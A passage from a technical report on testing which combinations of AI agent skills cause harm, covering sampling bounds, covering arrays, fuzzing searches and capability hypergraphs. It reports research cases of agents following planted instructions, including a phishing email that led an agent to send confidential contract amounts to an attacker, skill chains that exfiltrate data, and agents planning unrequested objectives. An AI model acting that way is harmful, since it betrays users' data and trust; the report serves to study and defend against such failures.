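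NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn worked, calls this the interaction rule in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* and acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence is also biased toward simple failures, because only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to analyze, and failures that need many conditions are probably harder to find and describe.

The software that planned the work of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention was the system most like an agent in these data. Testing all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of flaw in its planning, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when behavior depends on the order of events, as it can with skills. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type*, found that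 bugs triggered partly by indirect factors tend to have a higher strength, and that tests will catch them only if those factors are present.

Nobody has a comparable history of failures for agent skills, so their typical interaction strength is unknown. Most recent work on testing agents measures something else. *Skill Coverage* (2026) measures how much of one skill's documented behavior a set of tests exercises. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines five separate coverage scores, including one for tools and one for models, but full scores on those two wouldn't show that the tests had run each tool with each model. *M³-Test* (2026) applies combinatorial testing to models that answer questions about images, and points out that the choice of factors determines what the test guarantees. So a test that covers every pair of skills doesn't guarantee that each skill is tested with each model unless the model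 is also a factor.

### Covering every pair of 651 skills in 13 configurations

A covering array is a small list of test configurations that includes every combination of settings for every group of t factors. For three skills and t = 2, four configurations are enough.

| Configuration | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
| - | - | - | - |
| 1 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2 | Present | Present | Absent |
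| 3 | Present | Absent | Present |
| 4 | Absent | Present | Present |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: both skills present, both absent, and each one present without the other. Testing all subsets would take eight configurations. The saving grows with the number of skills because each configuration tests many pairs at once. According to *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer proved that the largest number of two-setting factors that N configurations can cover in pairs is

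k = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Twelve configurations cover at most C(11, 6) = 462 skills and 13 cover C(12, 7) = 792, so the 651 skills that passed SkillReact's check need 13. Even 40,000 skills would need only 19.

*Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) describes the construction for the mathematics software SageMath. With 13 configurations, the first contains no skills, and each skill appears in a different set of seven of the other twelve. Any two skills appear together at least once because two sets of seven out of twelve must overlap. Each skill also appears at least once without the other because the sets are the same size but not identical. The first configuration covers the case with neither skill and is also the no-skill baseline.

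The twelve remaining configurations contain about 380 skills each (651 × 7/12), too many for any agent to use properly. Claude Code gives a model a list of skill names and descriptions to choose from, and Yan and colleagues found that the default limit on this list was 8,000 characters for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and 6,000 for Opus 5. With 380 skills, 8,000 characters leaves 21 for each. For Opus 5, the limit was often too small even with two project skills, because the list also includes the skills that come with Claude Code. At least one of the two descriptions would have been lost in 95.8% of its lists, so the researchers raised the limit to 20,000 characters for their experiments.

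Crowding also undermines the mathematical guarantee. Suppose skills A and B cause harm together, but only when ten distracting skills are all absent. The harm then depends on twelve settings, and an array that covers all pairs may not include that combination. Interference between skills can therefore turn a pair effect into a high-strength interaction.

Covering arrays suit an agent with a short, fixed set of skills much better. Twelve skills need seven configurations, six of which contain eight skills on average. Running each configuration ten times, at one minute per run, would take 70 minutes, compared with 11 hours to test the 66 pairs separately. Adding other factors can lengthen the list considerably. For example, if the tester also wants to try each of five models on each of ten requests, the array needs at least 50 configurations.

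### Sets of a realistic size

A tester can avoid very large installations by fixing the number of skills in each set. A covering design is a collection of sets of a fixed size in which every pair of skills, or every group of t skills, appears together in at least one set. Unlike a covering array, it doesn't have to include the combinations in which some of those skills are absent.

The Schönheim bound uses a counting argument to give a lower limit on the number of sets needed to include every pair of skills. In a set of ten, each skill appears with nine others. To appear with all 650 others, it must be in at least 73 sets, since 650/9 is a little over 72. Across 651 skills that makes 47,523 places, which at ten places per set requires at least 4,753 sets. The same argument extends to groups of three or more skills.

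| Every group of | Minimum number of ten-skill sets | Time for ten one-minute runs of each |
| - | - | - |
| 2 skills | 4,753 | 33 days |
| 3 skills | 385,588 | 7.3 years |
| 4 skills | 35,474,097 | About 670 years |

These are minimums, and actual designs may need more. Covering all pairs this way would still take one machine about a month, compared with four years to run them separately. Covering groups of four this way, which Kuhn and colleagues thought worth testing in ordinary software, would be impractical without hundreds of machines.

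### Installing a pair doesn't test it

The 33-day estimate is based on the assumption that running an agent with ten skills tests all 45 pairs among them, but an agent uses only the skills that seem relevant to its request. *Skill Roulette*, a planned study of how reliably agents open skills, calculates that if a task needs four skills and the agent opens each independently with probability 0.6, it opens all four only 13% of the time.

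Agents may not use an installed skill even when it suits the request. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, agents used neither of two suitable skills in 38.0% of runs, and they ignored a suitable skill in 30.3% of runs when it was the only one. A harmless result from a run in which the agent used neither skill shows little about what happens when it combines them.

If a tester writes a separate request for each pair, a set of ten skills needs 45 requests and the 4,753 sets need 213,885, slightly more than testing each of the 211,575 pairs once. The covering design saves work only when one request leads the agent to use several skills. The tester should therefore record which skills the agent opened in each run and count a pair as tested only if the agent opened both.

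### What a random sample with no failures shows

Random sampling gives up on covering every pair and estimates how common dangerous combinations are. Suppose a tester draws N combinations at random, tests each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^N. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

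so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. *Skill Roulette* applies the same calculation to a different question. To show that an agent opens a skill more than 95% of the time, the researchers require 60 trials without a miss, slightly more than the 59 the formula demands.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 triples are dangerous takes about 30,000 clean random draws. At one minute each, one machine can finish in about three weeks. But 651 skills form 45.8 million triples, so that bound still allows for up to about 4,577 dangerous ones. To be 95% confident that there are none, the tester would have to test 95% of all the triples, about 43.5 million.

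The bound is also an average over everything that varied between draws. If each draw is one run of one triple, a failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean that about 4,577 triples always cause harm, or that ten times as many cause harm in a tenth of their runs. The bound covers only failures that the tester recognizes, so if the check catches half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/N.

Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones, because its precision depends mainly on the number of draws and hardly at all on the size of the registry. Yan and colleagues judged 1,878 pairs out of 43,022 candidates and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills has another doing the same job, with a 95% interval of 21.2% to 25.7%. A similar sample from a registry a hundred times larger would have been about as precise. But if none of the 1,878 pairs had a rare problem, that would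 only show that the problem affects less than about one pair in 600.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose one skill is dangerous in combination with each of the other 650, which makes 0.3% of all pairs dangerous. A tester who draws 3,003 pairs at random will almost certainly find a dangerous one. A tester who instead picks 78 skills at random and tests all 3,003 pairs among them has only a 12% chance of including the dangerous skill, and otherwise finds nothing. Both samples have the same number of pairs, but the second is much less likely to reveal a problem concentrated in one skill.

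Repeating a test until it passes also invalidates the bound. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 draws is clean about 5% of the time. A tester who discards every sample with a failure and starts again therefore has a better than even chance of getting a clean one within 14 attempts. *Skill Roulette* plans to revise and retest skills that miss a trial, but it will run 60 fresh trials once all the skills have passed.

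### Which combinations to draw

The 3/N bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Uniform sampling gives every combination in the registry the same chance of being drawn, so the bound describes the registry as a whole. Most users would rather know about the combinations people actually have.

The popular note-taking skill in SkillReact's dropper tests had 62 possible partners with known installation counts. According to Wang and colleagues, those partners had 706 installations in total, and the top three accounted for 309. A tester drawing partners uniformly would pick one of those three 5% of the time, while one drawing in proportion to installations would pick one 44% of the time.

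Installation counts still don't show which skills people install together. Suppose 10% of users have skill A and 10% have skill B, but 8% have both because one popular collection includes them. If the two are dangerous together, the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of testing them together depends heavily on what the tester draws. These rates are invented, and the last row assumes a request that suits both skills and an agent that opens each with probability 0.6.

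| What the tester draws | Chance that one draw tests the pair | Draws needed |
| - | - | - |
| A pair from all 211,575, uniformly | 0.0005% | About 634,000 |
| An imaginary user, who has each skill at its own installation rate | 1% | 299 |
| A real user's installed skills | 8% | 36 |
| A real user's session | 2.9% | 103 |

The last row needs more draws than the third because some sessions don't activate the pair. That row is still the best sample for estimating how often harm occurs in practice. The third row is better for finding out what users' installations make possible.

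The installations that Yan and colleagues reconstructed include 4,342 lists with at least two distinct skills. Sampling combinations from these lists would be much closer to real use than sampling from a registry, although it would miss many private installations. A clean sample would also be weak evidence about next year, because people will install different skills.

### Someone who chooses the combination

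A random sample bounds the risk to users whose combinations come from the same distribution, but not the risk from someone who deliberately picks the worst one. If one triple out of 45.8 million gives an agent a dangerous ability, a user with a random triple is almost certainly safe, but someone who knows the dangerous triple can install it every time.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tested a related problem, in which an agent had to choose a suitable tool from a pool of 300 while a program inserted five rival tools in each of ten rounds. The program gave the rivals plausible names and labels such as "official", and adapted them to the agent's previous choice. For two kinds of rival, the 95% upper bound on the agent's success, calculated from 1,000 trials, was about 20%, far below its success with the original pool.

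A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose well in all ten rounds. If the rounds were independent, a 20% success rate would correspond to about 85% per round, so the agents usually chose well. The models were also small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Yeon and colleagues report that rivals that didn't adapt to the agent's choices would have produced a bound close to the result for the original pool. A sample that ignores how an attacker reacts could therefore have made the same agent look safe.

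Their bound also holds only for the rivals their program generates, and a more skillful attacker might do better. Any bound from sampling has this limit, because an attacker doesn't have to follow the distribution the sampler specified.

### Finding the responsible pair

When a set of skills fails a test, the tester still has to find out which skills caused the failure. A ten-skill set contains 45 pairs, and a 380-skill configuration contains about 72,000. The covering array's results are not enough to identify the pair responsible, because 13 yes-or-no results have only 8,192 possible patterns and there are 211,575 pairs.

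Group testing finds a few responsible items in a large collection by testing many at once. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 for screening army recruits' blood, because one negative result from a pooled sample clears everyone in the pool. To find a responsible pair of skills, the tester can halve the possibilities with each test.

Suppose 12 skills fail when installed together, and the cause is the combination of skills 3 and 7. The tester installs the first seven, which fail, then the first four and the first six, which both pass. Skill 7 must therefore be one of the pair, so the tester keeps it installed and searches the first six for its partner. Skills 1, 2, 3 and 7 fail, while 1, 2 and 7 pass, so the partner is skill 3. This search took five tests. It would take at most eight for any pair among 12 skills, and at most 20 for any pair among all 651. Removing skills one at a time, the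 method described earlier, would take 12 and 651 tests.

Halving works reliably only if the agent is monotone. If distracting skills or random variation hide the harm, a passing result can send the search in the wrong direction. If the pair causes harm in only 5% of runs, each test needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of showing it. The 20 tests for 651 skills would then take 1,200 runs, or 20 hours. Even then, the tester should run the suspected pair alone, and each skill without the other, before blaming the combination.

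### Estimating rare behavior with fewer runs

Some recent methods estimate rare behavior without waiting for it to occur by chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution make a model produce extremely long or repetitive output. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate variations on them, and repeat. They record the share of prompts that reach the next level of severity at each stage, then multiply these shares to estimate the probability of the most severe outcome. If one prompt in ten reaches the next level at each of four stages, the estimate is one in 10,000, although no stage measures anything rarer than one in ten. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

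Nobody appears to have tried this with sets of skills, but it could work for chains. A tester could score each run by how many steps of a harmful chain the agent completed, keep the sets that got furthest, and vary them by swapping one skill at a time. It would work poorly where nothing visible happens until the last skill is added. When a reviewing skill's endorsement raised Opus 4.5's rate of harmful installations from zero to 100%, there was no partial failure for the search to follow. The probabilities also depend on the starting distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say theirs are reference measures, not estimates of how common the behavior is in real use.

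*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a different source of rarity, where the model only occasionally gives a harmful answer to the same prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations to make it less safe, samples from the altered model, and weights each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas it takes 30,000 clean runs just to establish a bound that low.

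For skills, this could help test a single suspicious combination on a given request, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations to check. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents usually don't have. An agent using skills can make many decisions and tool calls in one run, so the original and altered models may diverge further than they do in a single answer, which would make the weights less reliable.

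## Searching for the combinations most likely to matter

Most runs in a random sample test combinations that do nothing unusual. A directed search uses each result to choose the next test. Software testers already do this with fuzzers, programs that feed inputs to another program, watch for crashes and vary the most promising inputs. SkillFuzz (Hu and colleagues, July 2026) applies the idea to sets of skills.

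Skills that combine badly rarely cause crashes, so SkillFuzz looks for changes in a model's plans instead. It asks the model to write a plan for a task, first with no skills and then with a set of skills in its context. If the second plan differs enough from the first and contains an objective the user didn't ask for, SkillFuzz records that objective as an "implicit intent," which the researchers define as an objective that neither the task nor any single skill calls for.

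### Contracts and conflicts

SkillFuzz first has a language model read each skill's instructions and fill in a form called a contract. The contract covers what must be true before the skill runs, what will be true afterwards, what the skill modifies, what must stay unchanged, the skill's subject area and the kinds of action it takes. The model also rates its confidence in the contract from 0 to 1. Contracts only guide the search. They aren't enforced, so they can't support guarantees. Because the model reads only the instructions, a contract may also omit an effect that appears only in a script.

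An embedding model then turns each contract into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. SkillFuzz drops skills whose vectors are too far from the task's and ranks pairs of the remaining skills by how likely they are to conflict. A pair ranks high if both skills modify the same thing, or if their requirements about what must stay unchanged are incompatible. Skills with low-confidence contracts move up the list, because vague instructions make unexpected behavior more likely.

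### The search

The search builds a tree in which each node is a set of up to five skills and each step down adds one. It starts from single skills, the pairs most likely to conflict and some larger random sets. To choose where to go next, it follows the branches with the highest value of

average reward + 1.41 × √(ln(visits to the parent set) / visits to this set)

The first term favors sets that have produced findings, and the second favors sets that the search has neglected. SkillFuzz then adds a skill to the set. If the set has already produced a finding, SkillFuzz picks the skill whose contract is closest to the midpoint between the set's average contract and the latest finding. Otherwise it picks at random.

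The planning model writes three plans for each new set, and SkillFuzz compares each with the plan written without skills:

drift = 1 − similarity(plan without skills, plan with skills)

The search discards plans with a drift below 0.15. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the remaining plans and identifies any unrequested objective. An objective counts as new if its similarity to every earlier one in the same search is below 0.75. A new objective earns a larger reward if its plan drifted further.

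Reading plans is much cheaper than running agents. Yan and colleagues needed 542 hours of agent time and about $5,550 for 6,368 full runs, or about five minutes and 87 cents per run. A registry operator may also lack the files and services needed for a realistic run. Plans can also reveal actions that leave no trace in the finished work, such as sending data to an outside service.

### What "distinct" and "confirmed" mean

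The skills came from SkillsBench, a library of 196 skills. Hu and colleagues chose the ten tasks with the most relevant skills, including financial analysis and document editing, and ran 200 iterations for each task with each of eight planning models. At three plans per iteration, that allows up to 48,000 plans.

| Planning model | Objectives found, ten tasks | Mean drift |
| - | - | - |
| DS-R1-7B | 257 | 0.370 |
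| GPT-5-nano | 217 | 0.191 |
| DS-R1-LLaMA-8B | 184 | 0.191 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 142 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 125 | 0.219 |
| DS-R1-14B | 124 | 0.195 |
| DS-R1-32B | 99 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 | 0.158 |

These add up to 1,188, the basis for the abstract's claim of over 1,000 distinct objectives. But the objectives are distinct only within a single search, and each combination of task and model has its own search. If all eight models planned to save an unwanted audio file during the same task, that would count as eight objectives. The total also seems to include objectives found with a single skill installed, since the search begins with single skills and the paper says only that they don't dominate any category.

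All eight planners are small or lightweight models, and the least stable ones produced the most findings. Among the three DS-R1 models built on the same Qwen base, the number of findings fell from 257 to 99 as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would behave this way.

To check the findings, the researchers ran the 98 highest-risk combinations in a sandbox with a Claude-based agent that made its own plan. GPT-4o-mini then judged from the record of each run whether the predicted objective appeared, and confirmed it for 79 of the 98 (80.6%). That rate applies to the riskiest findings and can't be extended to all 1,188. GPT-4o-mini had also named the objectives, and the researchers didn't compare the results with runs of randomly chosen combinations, so nobody knows how often it would have confirmed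 an objective in those.

Hu and colleagues also found nearly identical rates for combinations found with DS-R1 models (80.5%) and with GPT models (81.0%), and conclude that the risk comes from the skills. Those percentages fit only 62 out of 77 and 17 out of 21. With 21 cases, a 95% interval for the GPT rate runs from about 60% to 92%, so the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

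### The missing control

SkillFuzz compares using a set of skills with using none, and never checks whether any one skill in the set would have produced the same objective alone. The definition of an implicit intent excludes anything a single skill prescribes, but GPT-4o-mini gets only the plan and the task, so it can't apply that exclusion.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to edit a PDF also planned to save the text as an MP3 file. It had a text-to-speech skill and an audiobook skill installed. In another, the agent produced a CSV report instead of the JSON file it was asked for, and one of its three installed skills was for reporting vulnerabilities in CSV. Either result could plausibly come from one skill. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* found that even benign procedures written by experts increased unsafe actions. A third example looks more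 like a real effect of combining skills. A skill for analysing contributions and one for processing CSV files led the agent to plan changes to datasets it was only supposed to read.

Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that the number of skills matters. Severe drift, defined as 0.5 or more, was rare with one skill but occurred in 66.5% of plans with five, a fourteen-fold increase. They attribute the severity to the combination, but a threshold can produce the same pattern without any interaction between skills. If each skill moved the plan by 0.11, four skills would give a drift of 0.44 and five would give 0.55, so only the sets of five would count as severe.

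Running each skill alone for the 98 combinations would take at most 490 runs. At the prices Yan and colleagues paid, those runs would cost about $430 and take less than two days of agent time.

### Targeted against random selection

The researchers compared SkillFuzz with five other search strategies on one task, a financial report, using DS-R1-7B and 1,000 iterations. These included a version without contracts, one that pursued only drift, and one that pursued only new objectives.

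| Strategy | Distinct objectives | With severe drift | Average skills per set | Pairs covered |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| SkillFuzz | 116 | 90 | 4.28 | 39.7% |
| Random | 121 | 64 | 3.05 | 94.5% |
| Without contracts | 101 | 55 | 4.56 | 12.8% |
| Drift only | 105 | 37 | 2.14 | 43.4% |
| New objectives only | 106 | 31 | 2.82 | 50.6% |
| Away from earlier findings | 67 | 40 | 4.64 | 5.5% |

Random selection found slightly more distinct objectives than SkillFuzz. SkillFuzz found 41% more objectives with severe drift, but its skill sets were larger, and larger sets drift more. Set size can't be the whole explanation, because the version of SkillFuzz without contracts used even larger sets and found fewer severe cases than random selection. A random search over sets of four or five skills would have been a fairer comparison. The choice of planner probably helped too, since DS-R1-7B was the only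 one of the eight whose mean drift exceeded 0.22.

Experiments that run the agent provide better evidence for targeting. Li and colleagues used a graph of possible handoffs to find their 612 chains, and 85.6% of tests of those chains succeeded with GLM-5.1. Success rates were much lower for links drawn at random from label matches (the 16.5% given earlier) and for links drawn from a simpler graph (18.2%). The random links came only from popular skills, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Runaway Reaction* similarly found that pairs chosen because their functions complement each other led to harm more often than random or merely related pairs.

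Targeting also produces a list of combinations short enough to examine. *SkillProbe* (2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and reported 75,373 risky links between them, too many to test by hand.

### Ranking chains of skills

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoSkill*, rank chains instead of sets. They describe each skill by which of seven things it takes in and puts out: files, network traffic, commands, memory, configuration, databases and messages. Two skills are linked if the first puts out something the second takes in, and the weight of the link is the share of the second skill's inputs that the first can supply. A risky chain starts with a skill that reads sensitive material and ends with one that sends it out, runs a command or stores something permanently. There may be a bridge skill between them. The score is

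score = product of the link weights × risk of the first skill × risk of the last skill

where the risks are 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the marketplace's own label. For a configuration reader (0.5), a formatter and an email sender (0.9), joined by links of weight 1 and 0.5, the score is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. The program keeps the ten best chains after removing those that make no sense for the user's profession. The researchers didn't compare high-scoring chains with random ones, so it's unclear how well the score predicts harm.

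Their benchmark has 380 tasks, one for each of five kinds of harm in 76 professional roles. Each task has a clean version and two with instructions planted by an outsider, for a total of 1,140 records. A language model judged the record of each run, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. They measured activation, whether the agent passed the same material from skill to skill to form the chain, separately from harm, whether the last step then had its harmful effect. SCR-Bench measured only the product of the two. The table gives percentages for chains of three skills when the planted text named no skills.

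| Model | Nanobot: chain formed | Nanobot: harmful effect | OpenClaw: chain formed | OpenClaw: harmful effect |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3 | 25.4 | 39.9 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 34.5 |

On OpenClaw, at least 90% of the runs in which the agent formed the chain led to harm. On Nanobot, another agent program, 47% to 71% did. A model can therefore have a similar overall rate of harm on both programs for different reasons, as DeepSeek-V4 does. The tests measured how agents respond to planted instructions and included no runs without the skills, so they don't show how much the skills contributed.

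The researchers also varied the length of the chain, using DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot. The average rate of harm rose from 35.2% with two skills to 55.4% with three, then fell to 37.8%, 33.6% and 21.8% with four, five and six. They suggest that one bridge skill makes the handoff look like routine work, while further skills give the chain more places to fail. This is a good reason to start a search with short chains. Long chains could still matter as much overall because there are so many more of them, although most would make no sense as work.

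### What a directed search can miss

A plan may not match what the agent does. For single decisions, the match seems close. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that two models acted against their stated decision only 0.7% and 1.8% of the time. An agent has more chances to change its plan over a whole task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines whether agents keep to their chosen approach on long tasks or go back to reacting one step at a time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss an agent that wrote a harmless plan while pursuing something else.

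Even an honest agent can't plan for what it hasn't read yet. In a case study by Li and colleagues, a user asked an agent to check their email and handle what was needed. The agent read a phishing message, followed its instructions and used a second skill to send confidential contract amounts to the attacker. A plan written before the agent opened the inbox would probably have looked normal.

The drift measure also has weaknesses. One added line that sends a file to a stranger may barely change a long plan, and SkillFuzz discards plans with small drift before any model reads them. A long, harmless addition can count as severe. Plans written without skills would also vary by chance, but SkillFuzz uses one such plan as its baseline, and the researchers don't report how much such plans vary. For GPT-4.1-mini, the mean drift of 0.158 was barely above the cutoff.

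The search is also limited by the model that scores it, GPT-4o-mini. If the model doesn't recognize a kind of side effect, SkillFuzz gets no reward for finding it and won't look for similar ones. The confirmation step also uses GPT-4o-mini, so it would probably miss the same side effects. Yan and colleagues handled this better by having two people check random samples of every step that relied on a language model.

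Narrowing the search can exclude real problems. When Li and colleagues stopped requiring that the agent be able to see the first skill's output, their search of the popular skills returned 126 chains instead of 13. On average, 40% of the 126 worked, which is about 50 chains, nearly four times as many as the strict search returned in total.

When a directed search finds nothing, there is no simple way to bound the remaining risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that statistical guarantees are much harder to calculate when earlier results influence later tests, because the tests are no longer independent. *STADS* (2018) proposes measuring the remaining risk by estimating the probability that the next test will reveal something new. SkillFuzz's lead in severe findings was still growing after 1,000 iterations, so its search was evidently not close to finding them all.

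A tester could reserve part of the budget for random draws and analyze them separately from the directed search. The 3/N bound would still apply to those draws, regardless of what the directed search found.

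## Graph models that compute what a set of skills can reach

Sampling and directed search find capabilities by running a model, while a graph model derives them from rules. Someone writes down which capabilities lead to which others, and a program works out everything that follows, including for combinations that nobody has run. Each calculation takes little enough computation to repeat for millions of sets of skills, but the results can be no better than the rules.

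*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents at length. Cosimo Spera works at the software company Minerva CQ, and the paper discloses a provisional patent on its methods, so he probably has a commercial interest in them. The basic method works and is fast, but several of the paper's more ambitious theorems are wrong and remain in the revised version.

### Why ordinary arrows can't mean "both"

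In an ordinary directed graph of capabilities, each point is a capability, and an arrow from A to B means that having A is enough to get B. Such a graph cannot correctly show that an agent can leak an expense ledger only if it can both read files and send messages. An arrow from "read files" to "leak the ledger" would mean that reading files is enough, and adding a second arrow from "send messages" would mean that either capability is enough. With no arrows, the graph would imply that no agent can leak the ledger.

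A hypergraph solves this with hyperedges. A hyperedge is a rule with a set of prerequisites and a set of results, and it applies only when every prerequisite is present:

{read files, send messages} → {leak the ledger}

One could instead add a point for "read files and send messages" to the ordinary graph. But the program would then need a special rule that makes this point available only when both arrows into it are active, which is equivalent to a hyperedge.

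The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A. In a capability graph, every route to a capability begins at a single capability that the agent already has. Two sets together therefore reach only what they reach separately:

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

Spera states this for closures that don't overlap, but it also holds when they do. A capability graph can never show an emergent ability, because anything reachable in it can be reached from a single starting point.

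Spera's conclusion that no graph with arrows between pairs can represent or detect a dangerous combination holds only if an arrow means that its starting point is enough on its own to reach its endpoint. Li and colleagues draw ordinary arrows between skills and find dangerous pairs, because a path in their graph needs every skill along it, and uninstalling either skill in a pair removes the path. Their graph is less reliable when one skill needs separate inputs from two others, because a path from either of those two can look complete even when the other is missing.

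The check by Wang and colleagues is a small hypergraph in which each of the ten prohibited combinations is a hyperedge leading to a harm. No chain is longer than one hyperedge, because none of the ten harms is a prerequisite for another.

### Computing a closure

To find a closure, a program begins with the capabilities the agent has, applies every rule whose prerequisites are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose three skills read a shared calendar, look up home addresses and post to a public web page. Two rules describe what they make possible together:

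{read calendar, look up addresses} → {know which homes are empty}

{know which homes are empty, post publicly} → {tell strangers which homes are empty}

No two of these skills reach the last capability, so testing every pair would miss it. The closure of all three reaches it in two rounds.

Rescanning every rule in every round wastes work, so Spera gives each rule a counter set to its number of prerequisites. The program keeps a list of unprocessed capabilities, which at first holds the starting set. It removes one capability at a time and subtracts one from the counter of every rule that requires it. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's results to the list, unless they have appeared before. Once the list is empty, the program has found the whole closure.

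Suppose there are n capabilities and m rules, each with at most k prerequisites and one result. Each capability joins the list at most once, and each rule's counter falls at most k times. The work therefore grows in proportion to n + mk, or O(n + mk). With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three prerequisites, the computation takes at most 16,000 steps.

Spera illustrates this with an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It has 12 possible capabilities and eight rules.

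| Rule | Prerequisites | Results |
| - | - | - |
| 1 | Understand the request | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules |
| 2 | User's profile, search flights, search hotels | Find the best price |
| 3 | Find the best price, check visa rules | Book a flight |
| 4 | Find the best price | Book a hotel |
| 5 | Book a flight, book a hotel | Issue an itinerary |
| 6 | Book a flight | Quote travel insurance |
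| 7 | Book a hotel | Recommend local activities |
| 8 | Book a flight, book a hotel, quote travel insurance | Offer a discounted bundle |

The assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the user's profile. Rule 1 applies in the first round and brings the total to five. The counter for rule 2 starts at three and reaches zero once the profile and the two searches are subtracted, so the assistant can find the best price, its sixth capability. Rules 3 and 4 then let it book a flight and a hotel, which brings the total to eight. The next round adds the itinerary, the insurance quote and the local activities (11), and the last adds the bundle (12). The program makes 14 subtractions because the eight rules have 14 prerequisites in total.

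Understanding the request reaches only four capabilities on its own, and the profile reaches only itself. Together they reach all 12 capabilities, including seven that neither reaches alone.

A planner that treats each arrow as sufficient might book the flight as soon as it has a price, without checking the visa rules. A fixed workflow and an ordinary graph each made this mistake in 19.0% of 500 simulated sessions. Spera generated the sessions from the same eight rules and acknowledges that they can't test the model.

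Spera calls a capability emergent if the agent can reach it but can't do so with one-prerequisite rules alone. In the Paris example, this picks out the same seven capabilities, but it doesn't always match the definition used in this report. Suppose a ninth rule let the flight and hotel searches together produce a map. Understanding the request would then be enough to get the map, yet Spera would count the map as emergent. For two skills A and B, a better calculation subtracts what each provides alone:

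new abilities = cl(N ∪ A ∪ B) − [cl(N ∪ A) ∪ cl(N ∪ B)]

Here N is what the agent can do with no skills installed. If the agent has a shell, N already includes reading files and sending data, so the calculation correctly shows that a file-reading skill and a network skill add nothing. The calculation requires computing only three closures.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's central result is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule:

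{u₁, u₂} → {f}

The rule needs both u₁ and u₂, so the closure of {u₁} is {u₁} and the closure of {u₂} is {u₂}. Both sets are safe. The closure of their union, {u₁, u₂}, also contains f, so the union is unsafe.

The proof is correct, and Spera considers its simplicity a strength. He also calls it the first formal proof of its kind for combinations of capabilities. But the rule it starts from already assumes that two harmless capabilities can combine into a harmful one, and only experiments can show how many such rules hold for real agents.

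Spera also concludes that any system that checks only individual components is incomplete, no matter how carefully people design the components. This claim is too broad, but it does hold if a joint rule leads to harm and the check allows each component to keep one of its prerequisites.

The similar proof in *Runaway Reaction* compares the possible sets of capabilities without using rules. If two skills have two capabilities each, all different, each skill alone has three non-empty sets of capabilities. Together they have 15, nine of which mix capabilities from both skills. Checking each skill separately misses those nine sets. The count does not show which of them are harmful, but a hypergraph can identify the harmful ones if someone has written the right rules.

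### Minimal unsafe sets

This model is monotone, because adding a capability never shrinks a closure. Every set that contains an unsafe set is therefore unsafe, so listing the minimal unsafe sets is enough to identify every unsafe combination. A minimal unsafe set reaches something forbidden but stops doing so if any member is removed. For example, Wang and colleagues prohibit ten combinations, of which only the seven pairs are minimal.

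Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. This would place it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have proofs a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any coNP-complete problem, and finding one would show that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The problem is easy. To check a set B, a program computes the closure of B and confirms that it contains something forbidden. It then leaves out each member of B in turn and confirms that the closure of the rest contains nothing forbidden. This takes at most |B| + 1 closures, or 11 for a set of ten, so the claim can't be true unless P = NP.

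Spera's proof is flawed because it starts from a problem that he wrongly treats as coNP-complete, deciding whether a set is a minimal one that overlaps every set in a given list. A program can solve this problem quickly by removing members one at a time.

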